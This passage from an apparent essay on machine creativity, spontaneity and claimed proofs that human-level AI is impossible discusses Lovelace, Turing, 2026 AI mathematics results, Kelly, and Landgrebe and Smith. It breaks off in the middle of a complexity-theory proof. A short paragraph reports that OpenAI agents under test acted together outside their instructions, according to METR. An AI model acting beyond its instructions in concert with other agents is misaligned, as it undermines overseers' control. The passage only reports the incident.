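Imitating a person's answers to new questions is harder. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. The model matched the person's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When people repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time, so Park and colleagues report the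 model's accuracy as 85 per cent of people's own consistency. Models given only facts such as age, sex and politics scored about 71 per cent on the same measure.

A high rate of matching answers can be misleading. If 85 people out of 100 answer yes to a question, a program that predicts yes for everybody is right 85 per cent of the time without distinguishing between them. A better test of distinctiveness is whether the models of people who score higher than others also score higher than the other models.

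By that test, the results are much weaker. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had each answered more than 500 questions with "digital twins" built from those answers, using 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, so replacing a crowd with its digital twins would make the answers more uniform.

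## Can a machine do what nobody ordered?

A machine that imitates a particular person's answers, however accurately, is still doing a job somebody gave it. According to the argument from spontaneity, machines can never do anything else. People usually state this argument in the words of Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Babbage's engine could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

Lovelace was introducing a plan for the engine to calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many parts of mathematics. In the passage, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warns readers against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths. She also expected it to help science indirectly, because arranging known formulas for a machine would show them in a new light. Her remark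 was about one design, and she didn't claim to prove anything about later machines.

### Turing's replies

Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could originate anything, but Turing pointed out that this isn't evidence that none can. Babbage's engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital computer that had this ability.

Turing answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by asking how anyone can be certain that their own original work didn't simply grow from a seed planted by their teachers. He also said that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry and assumed something false, such as that two voltages were equal. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine. But he said that being surprised by a person or a book takes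 just as much of a "creative mental act".

Surprise is a weak test, since a faulty appliance can also surprise its owner. Turing's better reply is that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Elsewhere in the paper, he gives the useful example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. That description determines the answer, but most of us have to search for it. The answer is 81, since (8 + 1)² = 81. Someone who programs a computer to find it knows how to order the search but may not know that the result will be 81. So Lovelace's remark can be true of a program's instructions even when nobody knew the result in advance.

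Turing also thought that machines could learn. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a success. He wrote that a teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside the pupil. The machine's basic rules stay fixed while learning changes less basic ones, much as ordinary laws change under a constitution. Donald Michie's matchboxes later worked this way.

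Turing also wondered how far a machine could take an idea that someone gave it. The machine might respond briefly and then stop, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Or the idea might lead to more and more ideas, as a single neutron can set off a growing reaction in a large enough atomic pile. He thought most human minds were like a pile that is too small, with each idea producing on average less than one further idea, and he asked whether anyone could build a machine in which each idea produced more than one.

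### Novelty, initiative and ends of one's own

"Spontaneity" covers at least three abilities. *Novelty* means producing something new. *Initiative* means starting an activity unasked. *Having ends of one's own* means pursuing something because it matters to oneself.

Novelty and acting without a request can occur separately. A composer who writes a startling symphony on commission produces something new at someone else's request. A thermostat that turns on the heating at three in the morning starts without a request, but it does nothing new, and it maintains the temperature its owner wanted.

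The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A child who works out unaided that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has done something impressive, but mathematicians already know the result.

### Does the credit belong to the programmer?

Robert Marks (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Is No More Creative Than a Pencil*, accepts that computers surprise people. A computer search can turn up a solution nobody expected. But he gives all the creative credit to the programmer, who chose the set of solutions to search.

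This reasoning gives far too much credit for choosing the set. The rules of Go determine every possible game, so the game's unknown inventors would also deserve credit for AlphaGo's move 37, and for Lee Sedol's winning reply two games later. Similarly, a language model chooses among strings of text that include *Hamlet*, but nobody credits the inventors of the alphabet with writing the play.

Marks could answer that programmers also design the search method. They do, and DeepMind's engineers deserve a great deal of credit for AlphaGo. But crediting them for training it doesn't rule out crediting AlphaGo for its play, just as we can credit both a pianist and her teacher.

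In Salvo's *Cannot Compute* (2023), Marks applies a test that Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues named after Lovelace. A machine passes if neither its programmer nor another expert can explain what it did. Marks says AlphaGo fails because it played Go, as its programmers had trained it to do, and he adds that it couldn't tell anyone the time.

Whether a program passes the test depends on what "explain" means. If a general account such as "they trained it to win" is enough, the test is almost impossible to pass, and a human professional who trained for years to win at Go would fail it too. If the explanation has to show why the program preferred one move to another, learned systems often pass, because no programmer can read the reason from millions of stored numbers. AlphaGo's inability to tell the time shows only that it is narrow. It may still be original, just as a composer who can't cook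 may be.

Marks also argues that computers cannot be creative because there are tasks they provably cannot do, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof is correct, but nobody has shown that people can do this for every program either, or that writing a good song requires it.

### New results from following rules

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi (2018), in *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, asks whether new results might come from following mechanical rules instead of breaking them. She thinks people doubt that machines can produce anything new partly because computing abstracts from lived experience, which they regard as the source of original thought. Fazi accepts that machines lack such experience. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov by working in a way completely unlike his, and she suggests looking for novelty in this "alien" mode of thought.

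She is right that following rules can lead to something new. In a formal proof, every step follows a fixed rule, but the theorem at the end may be one that nobody had proved before.

Her claim that machine thought is alien is harder to assess. She argues that we can't judge learned systems as imitations of human thinking, because even their programmers can't tell what goes on inside them. But if nobody can tell, we also can't know that their thinking is alien. KataGo's failure to recognise rings of stones is some evidence for her claim, but language models learn from human writing, and their answers are often disappointingly familiar.

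### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for novelty, because experts can usually check whether a proof is correct and whether it is new. Both checks are necessary. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, said he marked a problem as open if he personally didn't know a solution.

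A year later the evidence was much stronger, though uneven. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős in a run with a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 across all attempts.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough, so these numbers don't give a success rate.

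Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have versions in *Lean*, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

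Experts have looked more closely at one result, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function equals zero at certain points on a plane, and the positions of these points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that those in the strip lie exactly on its middle line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none lies to the right of 7/8. Mathematicians had been unable to rule out points arbitrarily close to the edge of the strip.

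If Riemann was right, the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to some number *x* is off by at most about the square root of *x*, ignoring some smaller factors. The weaker result allows an error of about *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. If *x* is 10<sup>24</sup>, the error could be about 10<sup>21</sup> under the weaker result, compared with about 10<sup>12</sup> if Riemann was right.

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the argument by 19 October, and that one called its implications "staggering". The result didn't come from the fixed procedure that OpenAI used for most of the others.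 The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that people edited the write-up to make it easier to read.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checking programs, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

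The checkers also had to confirm that the theorem in the files was the Riemann hypothesis and not some other statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they did, and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to a similar situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He says tens of its contributions left him in awe and gives one example, a surprising choice for the length of a chain of constructions at the centre of the proof. Turing would probably have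 seen this as an example of the growing chain reaction he described.

The checking programs tested the proof but not this account of who thought of what. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which went public that same week and so had an interest in Claude getting a large share of the credit. But Alpöge would also have had good reason to claim more for himself, and he admits he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. If his account is even roughly right, Marks can't give all the credit to people, because the person directing the work says crucial ideas weren't his. Claude didn't work alone, though, and a human chose the direction.

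The proof also doesn't show that people couldn't have solved the problem without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival draft of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. It also raises the possibility that the ability won't extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding, and that a model that can prove the hardest theorems may struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check whether guests will enjoy a wedding the way one can check whether a proof is valid.

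### Where did the idea come from?

A result can be correct and new to most people without being the machine's discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

The group's objection is about priority, so it matters even if everything Anthropic said about the enzymes is true. If Claude's answer drew on what the group had shared, it shows skill at using other people's unpublished work. If Claude reached the answer independently, the idea was new to Claude, but the group still had it first. Claiming a discovery with confidence would require a record of what the model had been given, and probably only Anthropic has one.

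A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's September solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Human scientists also argue about who had an idea first, but we can usually ask them what they had read.

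### Can a machine be an artist?

The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly thinks that solving a problem, however hard, isn't the highest kind of creativity. His example in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019) is the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who abandoned traditional keys and treated all twelve notes equally. The audience rioted at a concert he conducted in Vienna in 1913. Later musicians accepted his methods, which changed what people understand music to be.

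Kelly's argument runs roughly like this:

1. New work isn't creative unless some community eventually accepts it as good. A toddler at the piano may hit notes in an order that nobody has tried, but that isn't creativity.
2. Work of the most radical kind changes the community's standards, because people see in it a vision of how they should live.
3. We can't properly see such a vision in something we know to be the output of an algorithm, because an algorithm isn't a moral agent.
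4. So a machine can't be creative in this radical way.

He accepts that a machine could invent music as strange as Schoenberg's, and that experts might prefer its imitations of Bach to Bach's own music. He also limits his claim to deep learning and its successors.

A community could accept a machine's work, so the appeal to community doesn't exclude machines by itself. The third step has to exclude them. Suppose an anonymous score changes how a generation composes, and then somebody discovers that a program wrote it. Kelly could say the listeners were wrong to find a vision in it, but the composers would still have learned from it, and their music would remain changed. His argument therefore concerns how we ought to interpret a work, and doesn't show that a machine's music can't have the same effects as Schoenberg's.

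Kelly calls Go a "toy domain" because a good move is simply one that helps to win. AlphaGo changed players' ideas about which moves are good, but not about what makes a move good, so success at Go is weak evidence about whether a machine could change people's standards in music.

His argument that a machine can never massively surpass us in mathematical creativity is less convincing. He says that if experts can understand a machine's proof, the machine hasn't massively surpassed us, and if they can't, it isn't a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone.

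But understanding an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can check in seconds that 81 solves Turing's puzzle, and students regularly follow proofs they could never have invented. A machine could therefore be far better than us at finding proofs we can understand.

Alpöge's proof tests the other half of the dilemma. No human yet fully understands it, as the Fields medallist James Maynard notes in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the Lean organisations have certified it as correct. Kelly warned that mathematicians who accept proofs nobody understands would reduce mathematics to "a single bit of information: yes or no." Maynard seems to feel some of the same loss. He is "super excited" that the problem is solved, but finds it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million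 dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so here a community will decide what status the proof has, though the proof's validity doesn't depend on that decision.

### Comparing human and machine creativity

Kelly's radical innovators are rare, so most comparisons of people with machines involve more ordinary creativity. In January 2026 Antoine Bellemare-Pepin, Karim Jerbi and colleagues published a comparison of several language models with 100,000 people. One task was to list ten words whose meanings differ as much as possible. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any of the models, and the top tenth did better still. This task measures one ingredient of creativity and has little to do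 with whether people would want to read what a person or model writes.

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed readers whole poems by famous poets alongside ChatGPT's imitations. The readers correctly identified whether a human or AI had written a poem only 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other readers generally rated the AI poems more highly, but gave a poem lower ratings when told that AI had written it. Jefferson, who demanded a sonnet written from felt emotion, would presumably have approved of the lower ratings. However, the readers weren't experts, and ChatGPT was copying existing styles, which Kelly compares to an apprentice's work.

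Ideas can also look better than they are, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons based only on first impressions. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had language technology researchers judge research proposals without knowing who had written them, and the judges found an AI's proposals more novel than those of human experts. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned proposal. Once reviewers saw the finished projects, scores fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, which erased the AI's lead.

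These comparisons used much older models than those that produced the mathematics of 2026. Current models may do better, but a model that is better at proofs is not necessarily better at poems.

### Agents with nothing to do

In all these cases, a person asked for something. A chatbot normally does nothing until it receives a message, so machines can seem to lack initiative. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied what language models do when nobody gives them a task.

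He ran each of six models three times, with ten cycles per run. Software started each cycle automatically and gave the agent its final message from the previous one. The agents could store notes and message a human operator, who replied but didn't usually start a conversation. They had no other way to affect the outside world. Their instructions included the sentence, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

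Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In some, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. In others, it designed experiments on its own behaviour, and in the rest it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
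| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent began by writing an outline about ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. It then designed a search method with "negative" scents that mark bad routes, wrote a program for it and found four bugs by working through the code in its notes. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead.

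Nobody had asked for a new search method, so the agents did choose their own activities. But the instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so an agent that explored was following an order, though a very open one. The operator's replies sometimes influenced a run as well. After the operator remarked on being mortal, one Opus agent concluded that limited time gives life meaning.

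The consistency within models is also less striking than it looks. Szeider ran each model only three times, and most of them at settings that allow little randomness. He thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and built-in biases, not self-awareness. He also had the models rate how much conscious experience each run's record suggested, and the same record could get anything from 1 to 9 out of 10. The agents' remarks about their feelings are therefore poor evidence that they have any.

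In July 2026, according to the testing organisation METR, OpenAI agents under test acted together outside their instructions. Such initiative is a problem for developers, who want agents to notice what needs doing but stay within their instructions. The incident doesn't settle whether the agents had goals of their own, because an agent can depart from its instructions while pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

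### Ends of one's own

Even a machine that found brilliant proofs and chose its own projects might not care about any of them. Its goals come from its training and instructions, and we can usually say, at least roughly, who wanted it to have them. Critics conclude that a machine serves only other people's ends.

Human goals have causes too. Evolution gave us hunger and a fondness for our children, and parents and teachers added much of the rest. If a goal can't be your own because something else gave it to you, people have hardly any goals of their own, which is a reason to reject the argument.

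Critics can reply that whether a goal is our own depends on what happens after we acquire it. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano may come to love it, or may decide as a teenager to give it up. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is fully our own when we want it to move us. A language model can write that it endorses its goals, but its training could produce that sentence whether or not anything in the model corresponds to endorsement.

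Another reply is that living things have something at stake, because they die if they fail to keep themselves going, whereas a computer loses nothing by being switched off. And unlike a company choosing a machine's goals, evolution didn't choose ours to serve its own purposes. Defenders of machines can answer that parents sometimes choose a child's goals to suit themselves, and the child can still come to hold those goals as their own. Philosophers disagree about which of these differences matter, and about whether any makes human goals different in kind from a machine's.

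Turing compared the search for the "real" mind to peeling an onion. When we explain one function of the mind mechanically, we strip it off like a skin and find another underneath. We may eventually reach a skin with nothing in it. He admitted that this wasn't a convincing argument, and none of the results of 2026 show whether there is a "real" mind beneath the skins. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is equally valid whether or not anything inside the machine wanted to find it.

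A critic could still argue that machines can't match humans at choosing questions, because only a being with its own concerns can tell which ones are worth asking. Alpöge and OpenAI chose the problems their models worked on, so those results don't test this. A better test would be to have mathematicians judge new questions without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, and then check some years later which questions had led to further results.

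## Two attempted proofs that human-level AI is impossible

A blind comparison of questions from people and machines would take years to give a result. It would be unnecessary if someone proved that machines can never have general intelligence, and two groups of researchers each claim to have done so. Unlike Lucas, both draw broad conclusions about what machines will be able to do.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim that AGI, by which they mean machine intelligence as general as ours, is mathematically impossible. They argued this in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition 2025), and defend the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

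### The argument from complex systems

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are complex systems, and so are their natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are *non-ergodic*, which makes past observations an unreliable guide to what they will do next.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. A computer can only run mathematical models.
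5. So no machine will ever have general intelligence.

In a complex system, the parts affect one another, energy flows in and out, behaviour depends on context, and the range of possible states changes over time. Landgrebe and Smith contrast this with a "logic system", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. A clock can be very complicated and still be a logic system.

Their argument doesn't depend on the speed of computers. If nobody can construct an adequate model of human conversation, a faster computer will only run an inadequate model more quickly. Dreyfus had argued that nobody can write down all human skill as rules, and they extend his doubt to models that computers derive from data.

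### What "ergodic" means

A process is *ergodic* if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, if you throw a fair die 6,000 times, the average will be close to 3.5, as it will if 6,000 people each throw a fair die once.

Now suppose everyone receives a trick die at birth. Half the dice always show 1, and the other half always show 6. The average over many people is still 3.5, but each person's average is 1 or 6 for life, so this process is non-ergodic. Formally, an ergodic system can't be split into regions that it never leaves. The trick dice fail this condition because someone with a die that always shows 1 can never roll a 6.

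Landgrebe and Smith take their main example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount. That is a loss of about 5 per cent a round, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

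If four players start with £100 each and each gets a different one of the four possible outcomes of two rounds, they end up with £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, although three of them have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p. About 86 per cent of players have less than they started with, and a few players with very large winnings account for the high average.

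### From the gamble to machine learning

Developers usually test a learned system by measuring its average error on examples it hasn't seen. That average is a good estimate of future errors only if the system meets the same mixture of situations in use. The mixture in training is the *training distribution*, which we can call D<sub>0</sub>, and the mixture in use is the *deployment distribution*, D<sub>1</sub>. Landgrebe and Smith express the problem like this:

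D<sub>1</sub> ∪ D<sub>0</sub> ≠ D<sub>0</sub>

If we read D<sub>0</sub> and D<sub>1</sub> as sets of situations, the formula means that some situations that arise in use were not included in training. For example, a program that learned to recognise birds from summer photographs might make 2 mistakes in 100 on other summer photographs but 40 in 100 on photographs with snow. Landgrebe and Smith think the formula always holds for human behaviour, because people and their surroundings keep producing something new. A low error in training therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in future.

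That is a sensible warning, but "no guarantee" doesn't mean "impossible". A driver with a clean record has no guarantee of getting home safely, but usually does.

The argument also conflates non-ergodicity with a changing distribution, but a process can be non-ergodic while its distribution stays the same. A program trained on the trick dice of a thousand people would meet the same mixture of dice in the next thousand. It could also learn to predict all of a person's later throws from one throw. It would go wrong only if it had learned from a single person. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that human history is like that single person, since it has happened only once, but people have also had only that one history to learn from.

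Peters's gamble isn't hard for a computer either. A few lines of arithmetic give both averages, and a program can also work out how to play. If a player stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round, a win multiplies their wealth by 1.125 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. One win and one loss multiply it by 1.0125, so the typical player now gains about 0.6 per cent a round.

Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this objection, writing that the example is simple and doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But then their argument rests on the separate claim that real complex systems can't be modelled well enough, not on non-ergodicity.

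"Well enough" depends on the purpose. The atmosphere is turbulent, so it is a complex system by Landgrebe and Smith's standards. In 2023 DeepMind published GraphCast, a system trained on about four decades of weather records. Its forecasts for up to ten days ahead were more accurate than the leading conventional system's on 90 per cent of the measures compared. Landgrebe and Smith can accept this, because they allow partial models for limited purposes. But nobody can forecast the weather nearly as well without a computer, so a partial model of a complex system can be good enough to outperform people.

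Their book adds that even an approximate model will fail because its errors grow exponentially. Weather models do have this problem, so forecasters restart them from new observations several times a day. A driver similarly corrects errors by watching the road.

### Could a computer simulate a brain?

Physicalists, who think that everything about the mind is physical, have a more general reply. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the Church–Turing thesis from step-by-step procedures to physics. His proposal, now called the *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*, is that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He showed that a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If his principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, some possible computer could do whatever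 a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that in any case it doesn't supply the model. Simulating a brain this way would require equations for the interactions of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, the exact starting state of all of them, and a description of everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings. Nobody could ever measure all that. They call their position a strict materialism and don't claim that the mind is more than physical.

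This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the principle makes AGI a matter of routine engineering. But it weakens the thesis that AGI is mathematically impossible. If AGI is possible in principle and the obstacle is that nobody can get the model, then AGI is impossible only in the sense that writing out Turing's table for the Manchester computer is impossible.

They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. That is true, but a brain can't predict one either, so the simulation would only have to respond to events as well as the brain does.

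Other defenders of AGI appeal to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They add that it assumes a fixed function, whereas the right response to a remark may change from one conversation to the next. They are right on both points, but refuting an argument for AGI doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

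### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, reviewed the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He finds that the book mostly argues that no known mathematics can fully model a complex system, and then concludes that no mathematics ever could. The book says that such a model would take a discovery that goes further than the invention of calculus, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as ruling it out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, and that the opinion of two great physicists isn't a proof.

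He compares the argument with the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. The book claims the same kind of impossibility for AGI but doesn't derive a contradiction from assuming that AGI exists.

Another premise in the first edition was that human-level intelligence can only be built by reproducing the workings of the human brain in software. Rapaport rejects this because a machine could get the same results in another way. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Similarly, Deep Blue beat Kasparov without containing a model of any human brain.

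He also thinks the book demands too much accuracy. It says self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which no human driver has. He would judge the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do. An incomplete model may even be better than a complete one. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know the temperature of the air inside the balloon, and information about each molecule would only get in the way.

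In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith assert that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. They don't derive this from the rest of their argument, and it creates a problem for them, because if it is true, some physical systems can cope with new situations after learning only from the past. They can reply that brains don't do this by running a mathematical model. But their formula is about learning from past examples, whether by a computer or a brain, so people have no guarantee of coping with new situations either, and the argument would rule out human intelligence along with machine intelligence.

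People don't always do well in new situations either. Our sense of balance developed on the ground and misleads us in an aircraft. In a 1954 study at the University of Illinois, 20 pilots with no training in flying by instruments had to fly without an outside view. All of them lost control, after an average of 178 seconds. Pilots learn to trust their instruments because these machines are more reliable than their own senses when they can't see outside.

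### Flawed tests and a prediction

The rest of the 2026 paper argues that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve. The company found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory, so they had probably seen them in training.

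Landgrebe and Smith compare this with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark partly built from private code. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it was released, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older benchmark. They acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, which explains some of the difference.

They rightly concede that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis, because a test that fails to show an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing. The thesis therefore still depends entirely on the theoretical argument.

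But they also predict that machines will fail on tests whose material is always new and stays out of the training data, because they think machines can't cope with sequences of text that were absent from training. They wrote this on 9 October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra scored highly on ARC-AGI-3, which restricts access to its test games to keep them new and out of training data. The paper doesn't mention ARC-AGI-3.

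Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against the prediction, which was about any text absent from training. Defenders of the prediction could say that the games, like logic systems, are deterministic and closed. That would be a fair objection to calling Astra an AGI, but not to counting its success against the prediction.

### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022) make a related argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. One of their examples is an engine block, which is made to be part of a car but can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can say how many uses it has, and we can't deduce one use from another. Its sharp corners help crack coconuts but don't matter for holding down paper.

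Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that an algorithm can work only with the possibilities its designers built in, and that nobody can build in an endless list. Organisms find new possibilities because they have to keep themselves alive, which gives them goals and makes some features of their surroundings matter. The three conclude that AGI isn't achievable within the present algorithmic approach.

The simplest reply is that a machine doesn't need the list. Nobody can list every English sentence, but a program can still respond to a new one. Roli and his co-authors could answer that grammar generates the sentences, whereas no rule generates all the uses of an engine block. But people don't know all its uses either. To open a coconut with the block, a person or a robot only has to notice that it is hard and heavy and has corners.

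There is also some evidence that programs find uses for objects that nobody programmed them to find. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated players at hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and move it while standing on it, so they could get over the walls of the hiders' shelter. The researchers hadn't expected this.

The simulator's programmed physics did determine everything that could happen, and a critic can raise this as an objection. But the laws of nature also constrain everything we can do with an engine block, and neither they nor the simulator contained a list of uses.

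Even if only living things have purposes of their own, a person who wants a coconut opened can give a machine that purpose. Non-ergodicity may not distinguish organisms from machines either, because *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which cites Kauffman's work, gives a non-ergodic account of language models.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

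Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody can collect an adequate sample of human behaviour. The second attempted proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that even perfect samples wouldn't help an engineer. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, which would make a machine that thinks like us possible in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

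Their argument uses *computational complexity theory*, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while a method that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is far too many for any computer.

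van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from data. They call her problem *AI-by-Learning*:

- **What she has.** She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example is a pair, consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She also has a limit, K, on the length of her program.
- **What she has to find.** She needs a program no longer than K that chooses a behaviour people might show more often than chance would.

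The standard is very low. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, two of which a person might show. Random choice picks one of those two 25 per cent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Its margin over chance may shrink as situations get more complex, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she tries. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

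The proof links her problem to another one, called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone supplies pairs, each consisting of a string of 0s and 1s and a single answer, 0 or 1. They promise that either some short, fast program always gives the right answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is intractable.

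The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
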